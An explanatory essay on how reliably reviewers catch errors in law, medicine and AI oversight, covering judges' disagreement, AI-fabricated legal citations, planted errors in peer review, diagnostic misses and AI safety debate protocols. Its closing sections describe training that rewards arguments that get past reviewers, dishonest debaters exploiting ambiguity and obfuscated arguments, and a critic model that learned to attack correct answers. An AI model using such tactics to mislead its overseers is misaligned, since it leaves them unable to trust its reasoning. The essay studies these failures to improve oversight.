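Comparing judges of equal rank avoids the problem of authority. In a 1974 study, fifty federal judges read the same defendants' files and chose sentences. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%.

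If each application has one right answer and the two Miami judges received similar applications, their error rates must add up to at least 83%, an average of at least 41%, whatever share of the applicants deserved asylum. This calculation doesn't require knowing which decisions were wrong. These two judges were extreme, though, and most of their colleagues were closer together.

The calculation fails if some applications have no single right answer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that legal rules do not settle hard cases and that judges must then choose. On this view, two judges who differ in a hard case may both be acting properly. Ronald Dworkin replied that even a hard case has a right answer, which a judge can reach by finding the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Hart's view is plausible for the sentences of 1974, when federal law left judges a very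 wide choice. It is much less plausible for asylum, where the statute defines who counts as a refugee and the answer should not depend on which judge hears the case.

When judges decide similar cases differently, the disagreement shows error if the law sets a definite standard, and otherwise shows at least that luck affects the result. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct decision than it seems, because judges have similar training and can make the same mistake. They also seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they lack the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for trusting an expert's intuition.

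### What opposing counsel add

Courts rely on opposing lawyers as well as judges to find errors. Each side pays a lawyer to attack the other's argument, so a capable reader has a strong motive to find the flaw. Clark's lawyers did find it, but this check depends on conditions that often aren't met.

Sometimes no opponent is looking for errors. Most American criminal defendants plead guilty, so nobody challenges the evidence against them at trial. In the General Motors deal, the lawyers on both sides wanted the same forms filed, and none of them gained by looking for mistakes. The creditors who would have gained from finding the mistake learned of it only because JPMorgan told them.

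The sides may also be badly matched. Philadelphia used to assign about one in five poor murder defendants to its public defenders and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers, almost at random. A 2012 study by James Anderson and Paul Heaton found that the public defenders' clients were convicted of murder at a 19% lower rate. The study could not show which convictions were mistaken, but the evidence against the two groups should have been about equally strong, so the lawyer made a large difference. Ronald Williamson, one of the prisoners Gross and colleagues describe, was sentenced to death in Oklahoma in 1988. He won a new trial nine years later because his lawyer had represented him so poorly, and a DNA test exonerated him in 1999.

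Even well-matched lawyers cannot argue about evidence that neither side knows about. The pathologist in the Clark case, Alan Williams, had sent samples from her younger son, Harry, to a laboratory, which found the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in his spinal fluid. That fluid is normally sterile, and an expert later concluded that infection had probably killed him. Williams told neither side. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, Williams answered accurately but did not mention the laboratory results. The Court of Appeal described his approach as "If I can discount it, nobody else need consider it", but accepted that he had acted in good faith and had dismissed the results as irrelevant.

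Both sides can also miss a legal argument. JPMorgan approved the General Motors forms as the representative of one group of lenders, but the mistaken form cancelled a claim it held for another group. Troutman's *Second Circuit Won't Save Secured Creditor From "Mistakenly" Authorized Filing* finds it curious that neither the briefs nor the court seem to have addressed how approval in the first role could count as approval in the second. The argument might have failed, but with so much money at stake, JPMorgan's lawyers had a strong reason to make it.

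### Invented citations and misread precedents

Since 2023, courts have had to deal with legal citations that AI tools made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions that discuss such material. It had an estimated 712 entries in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026), a separate count by a barrister, includes both confirmed and suspected cases.

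These counts of decisions aren't error rates, because nobody knows how many false citations went unnoticed. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. In New York, opposing lawyers uncovered one attorney's false citations, and the judge ordered him to pay them nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Delaware, the court itself found some false citations.

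The search exposes invented authorities only if somebody runs it. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder case in which invented precedents are attributed to both the prosecutor and the trial judge. The state's supreme court threw out the trial judge's order in May 2026. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

A real case that a lawyer misdescribes is harder to catch than an invented one, because a search finds it and the citation looks sound. Somebody has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the point. Charlotin's database records invented, misquoted and misrepresented authorities separately. Of 50 consecutive entries from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 48 specify what was wrong. Invented material appears in 42 of those and misrepresented cases in 15, but a court objected to misrepresentation alone in only one. The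 other 14 filings also contained something invented or misquoted.

AI tools may rarely misread a case without also inventing something. More probably, judges and opponents read the cited cases closely only when something else makes them suspicious. A misreading on its own looks like an ordinary mistake by a lawyer, so a court would have little reason to mention AI, and the case would never enter the database.

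Tools that search real case law fabricate less but still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products. They also counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that did not support the claim. The products they tested are now old, so current rates may be quite different.

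Correcting a citation can also leave a misreading of the case in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's subcommittee on AI, who learned that the cases cited in his filing were real but the quotations were not. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called it a coverup.

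### Measuring a detection rate for law

A study could measure how often opposing counsel catch errors by planting one in each of 400 briefs from closed cases. Half the briefs would contain a misread precedent and half a fallacy like Meadow's. Lawyers who did not know the cases would write replies, half of them with five hours and half with forty. With 100 briefs for each combination, the study would measure each detection rate to within about ten percentage points and show how much detection depends on time. Another 100 unaltered briefs would be used to count false alarms. Judges would then read each brief with its reply and decide whether the alleged error was real, because the Clark case suggests that courts may fail to recognise an error even when counsel point it out.

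Measuring the rate of natural errors would require an audit. Auditors could draw 1,000 citations at random from published judgments and have two specialists separately judge whether each cited case supports the point. If about 5% did not, the sample would give the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The specialists should not know which court wrote the judgment or whether a higher court later reversed it, since either fact could sway them. They would also need to separate readings that no competent lawyer could defend from readings that are merely debatable. If they often disagreed about where a reading belonged, even a perfect search for errors would not produce a single detection rate for law, and the disputed cases would support Hart's position over Dworkin's.

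The best audit of wrongful convictions would test old biological evidence from a random sample of cases, whether or not the prisoner had asked for it, so that the result wouldn't depend on who had a determined lawyer. An earlier estimate cited by Gross and colleagues found that 3.3% of death sentences for murders involving rape in the 1980s were wrongful, but it rested on only 11 exonerations. Random testing would still cover only crimes that leave biological evidence, and DNA tests account for just 18 of the 142 death-row exonerations that Gross and colleagues counted by cause.

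## Medicine: do later outcomes reveal the errors experts miss?

We would expect doctors to learn of their mistakes more often than judges do, since a patient with a missed disease may come back sicker, and a pathologist can look for the cause of a death. Medicine also has unusually good measurements of how well experts check one another's work, because medical journal editors have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many reviewers reported.

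### Planted errors in manuscripts

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues tested the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with a manuscript describing a fictitious trial of propranolol for migraine. It contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of the 262 reviewers who received it, 203 sent back a report. On average they found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the conclusions did not follow from the results.

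Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran a similar experiment the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who replied mentioned an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers, or asking some to sign their reports, made no clear difference. One group did not know the paper was part of an experiment and did about as badly as the rest, so low stakes probably don't explain the result.

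Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported a larger *BMJ* experiment in which 607 reviewers each received the same three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
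| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 607 enrolled | 9 | 2.58 (29%) |
| Second paper | same group | 9 | 2.71 (30%) |
| Third paper | same group | 9 | 3.0 (33%) |

If two reviewers each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find 51%, and three would find 66%. Real reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so those totals are probably too high.

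One of the *BMJ*'s reviewers thought the experiments understated what reviewers noticed. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, she recalled that she had told the editors the paper had a number of fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more. Richard Smith, who had edited the *BMJ* at the time, replied there that she had no evidence that many others did the same, and that most reviewers still miss most errors.

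Baxt's results mostly support Smith. Reviewers who recommended rejection listed 39% of the major errors, compared with 30% for those who wanted revisions and 17% for the 15 who would have published the paper. If reviewers had listed few errors because they had already seen enough to reject the paper, those who recommended rejection should have listed the fewest. Still, the letter gives good reason not to treat an incomplete list as a wrong verdict. In the *BMJ* experiment, 76% of reviewers without training recommended rejecting the second paper, although they found only about two of its nine major errors.

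Training peer reviewers helped only briefly. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, against 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months later there was no sign of a benefit. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others and found no effect on the quality of reports, though the estimate was imprecise. In two of the comparisons, reviewers received the editor's rating of their report as feedback, but they could not learn from a rating which errors they had missed.

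Natural errors may be even harder to detect. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people to search the tables and figures of a published heart-failure study for statements that could not both be true. There were 39 such discrepancies. For example, one group's oxygen uptake went from 1,546 to 1,539, a fall of 7, but the table gave the change as −29.3. The readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and 62% found none. Half were medical students and the typical reader spent 20 minutes, so it isn't fair to compare them with journal reviewers. But even those who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes found only 11.5%.

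None of the 260 readers noticed that the paper implied a patient had scored −24.8 on a scale from 1 to 4. If all the discrepancies had been equally easy to spot, the chance of every reader missing a given one would have been about 1 in 250,000, so some errors must be much harder to see than others.

### False data that the manuscript does not reveal

Reviewers usually see averages and percentages, not each patient's measurements, so a paper can be consistent and well argued even if its data are false. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined 526 trials submitted to a journal he helped edit. He had a spreadsheet of each patient's data for 153 of them. He found false data in 67 of those (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). He judged 40 of the first group (26%) and 3 of the second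 (1%) to be fatally flawed, and called these "zombie" trials.

Carlisle's definition of false data includes copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not the authors knew about them. Occasionally the manuscript alone exposed the problem. One paper gave 32 patient counts, all even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, that would happen by chance about once in 4 billion papers. More often the evidence was in the order of the data. Carlisle had edited one trial through five revisions without suspecting anything, and the journal published it in March 2019. When he later got the spreadsheet and sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight, he found blocks of values that someone had copied from one set of patients to another.

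The trials behind the 44% and the 2% differed in more than whether Carlisle had their spreadsheets. At first he asked for spreadsheets mainly when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal routinely asked for them for trials from seven countries with many submissions. His figures imply that 59 of the 137 spreadsheets received from then on (43%) had false data, so suspicion about particular papers can't account for most of the difference. The choice of countries might account for some of it. Carlisle also made the judgments alone, knowing where each trial came from, which he admits may have magnified any bias he had. On the other hand, he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look, so he must have missed some.

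On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study, based on data from a company called Surgisphere, that linked hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates in Covid-19 patients. The data purportedly covered some 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. Within days the World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. Readers then noticed that the study reported more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, and on 4 June three of the four authors withdrew the paper. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper within about an hour. According to Carlisle, all but one of the authors had been unable to see the patient data.

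The *Lancet* paper survived for 13 days, nearly as short a time as Chen's lattice algorithm, probably for the same reason. Many people urgently wanted to know whether it was true, and they could compare its data with a public count of deaths. Most anaesthesia trials attract no such attention. Journals later published about a third of the submissions in which Carlisle had found false data, including 15 that he considered fatally flawed.

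### How often doctors miss a diagnosis

An autopsy can show whether a diagnosis was correct, a check that journal reviewers lack. In a systematic review of 53 autopsy series covering about 40 years, doctors had missed a disease that was a main cause of death in a median of 23.5% of autopsies, with individual series ranging from 4.1% to 49.8%. In a median of 9.0% of autopsies, the missed diagnosis would probably have affected the outcome if doctors had known about it. After adjustment for differences between hospitals, the first rate fell by about 19% per decade and the second by about 33%.

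These rates come only from autopsied patients, and because doctors and families decide which bodies to examine, they don't apply to all patients or even to all who die. The reviewers estimated that a modern American hospital would find a major missed diagnosis in about 24.4% of autopsies if it examined 5% of deaths, but in only 8.4% if it examined every death. Doctors seem to select the doubtful cases to some extent, but several studies found that they had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would turn up a surprise.

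In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues tried to cover living patients too. For 15 dangerous diseases, including stroke, sepsis and lung cancer, they took rates of missed or delayed diagnosis from 47 clinical studies of about 943,000 patients. They multiplied these rates by the number of new cases each year, and used average rates for other infections, cancers and diseases of the blood vessels. Across these three disease groups, doctors missed or delayed 11.1% of diagnoses, and 4.4% of patients died or became permanently disabled after such an error, which came to 603,000 serious harms a year. Earlier clinical studies had found that these groups accounted for 75.8% of such harms, so dividing 603,000 by 0.758 gives a national total of about 795,000, including 371,000 deaths.

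That total is much less certain than the 11.1%. A stricter way of counting cases reduces it to 549,000. The basic rate of harm per error comes from only five studies, with 374 serious harms in total, and the researchers adjusted it for each disease using malpractice claims. They also concede that nobody knows how many of the patients would have survived with a prompt diagnosis. Autopsies provide a partial check. Newman-Toker's method gives about 105,000 deaths in hospital a year, and an estimate based on autopsies gives 82,000 (range 51,000 to 128,000). Neither figure includes false alarms, such as treatment for a disease the patient never had.

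Detection rates vary greatly between diseases. In *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high*, Newman-Toker says doctors miss about 1.5% of heart attacks but 17.5% of strokes. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can usually settle the question within hours with a blood test and an ECG. There is no comparable blood test for stroke, and a patient whose only symptom is dizziness usually has something harmless. The quicker feedback may make doctors better at recognizing heart attacks, as Kahneman and Klein would expect, but the tests would lower the miss rate even if doctors learned nothing from them.

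### The gorilla in the lung scan

Some missed findings are in plain view. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five CT scans of lungs for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. To the last scan they had added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. All 24 could see it when shown the scan again.

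Radiologists aren't trained to look for gorillas, so the gorilla experiment alone is weak evidence about missed disease. In 2021 Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues published a more realistic version, using a scan with a breast tumour about nine centimetres across. Of 50 radiologists looking for lung nodules, 66% missed the tumour. When the researchers asked 30 other radiologists to look for any abnormality, only 3% missed it. Those who missed the tumour could recognize one, but they were searching for something else. Mathematics referees run a similar risk if they read closely only where they expect the difficulty to be.

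### Why doctors learn little from outcomes

Many patients recover no matter what the doctor decides. If a doctor mistakes a small stroke for an ear problem and the dizziness fades within a week, the recovery seems to confirm the diagnosis. Other patients go to a different hospital, move away or die at home, and nobody tells the first doctor.

Suppose an emergency doctor sees 20 patients with strokes in a year and recognizes 16 of them. Of the four she misses, two get better without treatment, one goes to another hospital and one comes back. She learns only of the one who comes back, so she counts one miss in 17 strokes, or about 6%, when her true miss rate is 20%. She may become more confident in the wrong figure as she gains experience.

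Autopsies could correct some of this, but hospitals do fewer than they used to. *The decline of the hospital autopsy* (2004) found that the rate in Australian hospitals fell from 21% of deaths in 1992–93 to 12% ten years later. The US rate was already down to about 5%. *The vanishing nonforensic autopsy* (Shojania and Burton, 2008) pointed out that autopsies had become rare even though they still often revealed diagnostic errors. Better scans give doctors a reason to think an autopsy is unnecessary, but only an autopsy or something like it would show whether they were right in a particular case.

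Even a known outcome may not show that anyone made a mistake. Drew told the University of Utah that many radiology errors are visible when someone goes back to the scan after something has gone wrong. But a radiologist who knows where the tumour grew will see a faint shadow there that a careful colleague could reasonably have ignored. A fair test of the original reading requires a second reader who does not know what happened to the patient.

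### Accepted treatments that failed a trial

A doctor who gives a harmful treatment may have even less chance of noticing the error. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. The error was to assume that the extra beats caused the deaths, or at least that the drugs would do no other harm.

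A trial published in 1991 compared the drugs with a placebo. After about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). A cardiologist with 20 such patients would have expected between one and two deaths with the drugs and fewer than one without. No doctor could have detected that difference alone, but any doctor could see on a patient's recording that the extra beats had gone.

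Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected failures of this kind in *A decade of reversal* (2013). They read every original article in a leading medical journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40.2%), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result they call a *reversal*. Another 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

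The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. A follow-up by the same group, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomized trials, or 13%. Many of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed. Without them, the share is 396 of 1,644, or 24%. The two surveys selected articles somewhat differently, so the true share in either could be higher or lower, and systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. Still, hundreds of practices in ordinary use failed when researchers compared them with something simpler.

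### AI second opinions

An AI system can now give a hospital a second opinion on every case. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and rated the risk, and in most cases only one radiologist then read the image.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in January 2026. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. Another 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI learned they had cancer between screenings. Of all these cancers, screening detected 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with about the same rate of false alarms.

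These detection rates may overstate the AI's benefit. It helped radiologists find 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years, a difference small enough to be chance. If they had been missed, some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced after those two years, and some might never have caused symptoms. The trial shows convincingly that one radiologist with AI is about as safe as two without it. It will take longer to establish whether missing the extra cancers would have been an error that the usual readers regretted.

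In Germany, an AI system issued alerts only after a radiologist had judged a mammogram normal. Nora Eisemann and colleagues reported in 2025 that these alerts led to 204 breast cancer diagnoses among about 261,000 women. The study was not a randomized trial, but the first reader had missed all 204 cancers before the alerts.

Outside radiology, Robert Korom and colleagues studied an AI assistant in 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi in 2025. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and warned clinicians during a visit when it found a likely mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors rated the records of a random sample. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. Most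 people who visit a clinic get better anyway, so the improvement that doctors saw in the records barely showed in patients' outcomes. The assistant may also have made the records look better than the care actually was.

Wrong advice can make doctors much less accurate. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave doctors trained in using AI six cases, each with a suggestion from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the rest. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 23 percentage points. Experience protects doctors only partly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and about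 45% when it was wrong.

More accurate models will give wrong advice less often, but doctors may then check the advice less. Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, as in the German alerts, is a sensible precaution. The two opinions are then initially independent, and a disagreement shows where to look again.

### Comparing outcomes with blind re-reading

No study described here used both later outcomes and blind re-reading to look for errors in the same cases. Researchers could do this with 20,000 chest scans, chosen at random from those that radiologists had reported as showing nothing serious at least three years earlier. The scans would need to come from a country where health records follow patients from one hospital to another. One team would search the records for later diagnoses of diseases that might have been visible on the scan. Separately, a different radiologist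 would read each scan without seeing the first report or knowing what happened to the patient.

A panel would then decide which of the reported errors were real, without knowing which method had reported each one. The panel should also see scans from patients who stayed healthy, each with a randomly marked spot, to measure how often hindsight alone makes a shadow look like a tumour.

If 2% of the scans contained a serious disease that the first reader missed, there would be 400 errors to find. Suppose the records revealed half of them and re-reading revealed 60%. The overlap between the two sets would give each method's detection rate to within about seven percentage points. It would also give an estimate of how many errors both methods missed. This estimate would probably be better than one from two reviewers, because a record search and a radiologist miss errors for different reasons. It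 would still be too low if the tumours that are hardest to see are also the slowest to cause symptoms.

At ten minutes a scan, the re-reading would take about 3,300 hours, or less than two years for one radiologist. It will probably reveal more errors than the records do, because the image still contains all the evidence the first reader had. Emergency visits need a separate sample, because re-reading their notes could easily reveal fewer errors than the records do. The notes contain only what the first doctor thought to ask and write down, so a second reader may see no sign of the stroke that brought the patient back a week later.

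## Can a dishonest arguer hide an error from an equally able opponent?

Apart from false data in some medical trials, nearly all the errors described so far were honest mistakes. Alfred Kempe believed his proof, and Phillip Rogaway believed that OCB2 was secure. Honest mistakes occur wherever the author's knowledge or attention fails, but a dishonest author can choose where to put an error.

Suppose a referee finds 90% of the errors in difficult passages and 10% of those in passages that look routine. If an honest author's errors are split evenly between the two, the referee finds half of them. A dishonest author who puts every error in a routine-looking passage cuts the detection rate to 10%, even though the referee reads just as carefully. Detection rates for honest or randomly planted errors therefore don't reliably predict how often referees find errors that an author has deliberately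 hidden.

AI training can have the same effect without any intention to deceive. If training rewards a system for the arguments reviewers accept, and reviewers catch 90 of 100 flawed arguments, the system is rewarded for the ten they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Supporters of debate hope to counter this pressure by giving an equally able opponent a reason to look for errors.

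### Experiments with human debaters

A team at OpenAI tested this hope on people in late 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates between two people who understood a physics problem, held before a judge who did not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The problems came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into exactly that much, while the air weighs almost nothing.)

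The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The researchers therefore split the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. The judge decided only the last and narrowest dispute.

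Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In a problem about an iceberg with air inside, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but it doesn't follow that the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" includes the air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

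Barnes and colleagues addressed this with *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point. The copy cannot adapt its answer to what came later. People cannot be copied, so in one version of the human debates, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

By December 2020 the researchers had added rules against several other tricks, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, but one problem remained that they could not fix. They also screened the judges, who had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected attentive people who still needed the debate.

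### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but can reply only that some step must be false. Cross-examination catches debaters who contradict themselves, but one who doesn't know which step is false can answer every question consistently.

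Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For any prime *p* above 2, dividing 2^(*p* − 1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not give its factors, 7 and 13. Suppose the dishonest debater says RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater who could tell which one for every *X* could factor the number.

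Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge in practice. The honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so a failure to find a factor proves little, whereas anyone competent could find any mistake in the proof that the primality test works. They saw no such difference in the physics problems, where right and wrong answers both needed long arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could produce an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying.

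Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a single flaw, and nobody knows where the flaw is. An opponent who challenges one step at random has a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees a step that holds up. To have an even chance of finding the flaw, the opponent must challenge 50 steps.

The judge can't just believe an opponent who insists that something is wrong, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an honest argument also has 100 necessary steps, each 99% reliable. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being sound. A judge who is 99% sure of every step should therefore doubt the conclusion, whether it is true or false. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step. In the physics debates, honest arguments had already reached about 30 claims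 when less than half of the argument was laid out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

Long arguments are dangerous when a single false step can ruin them. If instead at least 20 of the 100 steps had to be false for the conclusion to be wrong, an opponent who challenged ten at random would expose a false one about 90% of the time.

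The American and Japanese topologists with contradictory proofs had the same difficulty, though neither team was lying. Barnes and Christiano attribute it to a gap between what experts know and what they can write down, which Thurston also described. They think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than those experts could prove step by step to a layperson.

This undercuts the original case for debate, which assumed that both sides play perfectly. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that that debater could verify with that power.

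A judge who responds by trusting the critic more makes the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. The 2026 post *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training one AI system to propose answers to competition mathematics problems and another to criticize them. The critic learned to attack every answer harshly, sometimes after agreeing that it was correct, and a weaker AI judge rejected more and more correct answers. The proposed answers still became more accurate, so training can help even when the verdicts get worse. But the judge could not have used the critic's certainty to tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

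### How rare are they?

Barnes and Christiano described examples but did not measure a rate. When asked whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, they replied that nobody had tested this systematically. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to produce for most false claims.

Barnes considered this possibility in the 2025 discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She found it plausible that the general method she had sketched for producing such arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her experiments had used poor tactics, since they might have won by offering several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain. But she thought some knowledge could never be defended this way. For example, a system that learns to translate from unpaired text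 may translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument to show that it is correct.

Another reply is to make the debaters write out their complete argument in steps a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) gives protocols of this kind in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a dishonest one with far more. But the written argument may be impossibly long for the questions where people most need help.

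### Prover–estimator debate

In the debates described so far, the honest opponent has to point to the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. One AI system, Alice (the *prover*), gives an answer and defends it. The other, Bob (the *estimator*), only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

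1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
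4. A random draw from these probabilities tests whether they fit the figure Bob gave before. If they imply a higher or lower figure and Alice predicted the direction, she gains on average and Bob loses the same amount. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, where the stakes are higher.
6. In the last round a human judges the remaining claim. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

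Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. His figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the test in step 4. If she picks a subclaim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero. Bob has therefore withstood her challenge without finding the false subclaim.

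Now suppose all 100 subclaims are true and a dishonest Bob gives the same figures. An honest Alice gains 0.01 every time, so someone would need to run about a hundred debates to distinguish her gain from zero, about as many as there are steps.

The protocol does better when an argument is *stable*. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion is wrong is never more than ρ × ε, however the errors are combined. For the chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, Bob has to cast doubt on about a quarter of the favorable studies, so his estimates for them must be off by 25 percentage points on average. Here ρ is 4, and Alice can easily profit from such large errors.

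The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice with a stable argument whose subclaims she can answer correctly can guarantee herself a minimum average reward against any Bob, however powerful. If she often gives wrong answers, some Bob with computing power not too far above hers can keep her average reward below that minimum, whether or not her arguments are stable. Alice must commit to her strategy first. When neither side can gain much by changing strategy under that rule, she therefore answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a tolerance fixed in advance. For ε = 1%, this lower bound is 95%.

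The theorem is about averages over many debates, so it doesn't guarantee the verdict in any single one. It proves that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't show how to train him, because the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step. The computation Bob needs also grows at least as fast as 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so my example with 100 in one round would be infeasible in practice.

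The first version of this theorem was wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the earlier ones, and the result did not follow. The new definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026, 13 months after the original.

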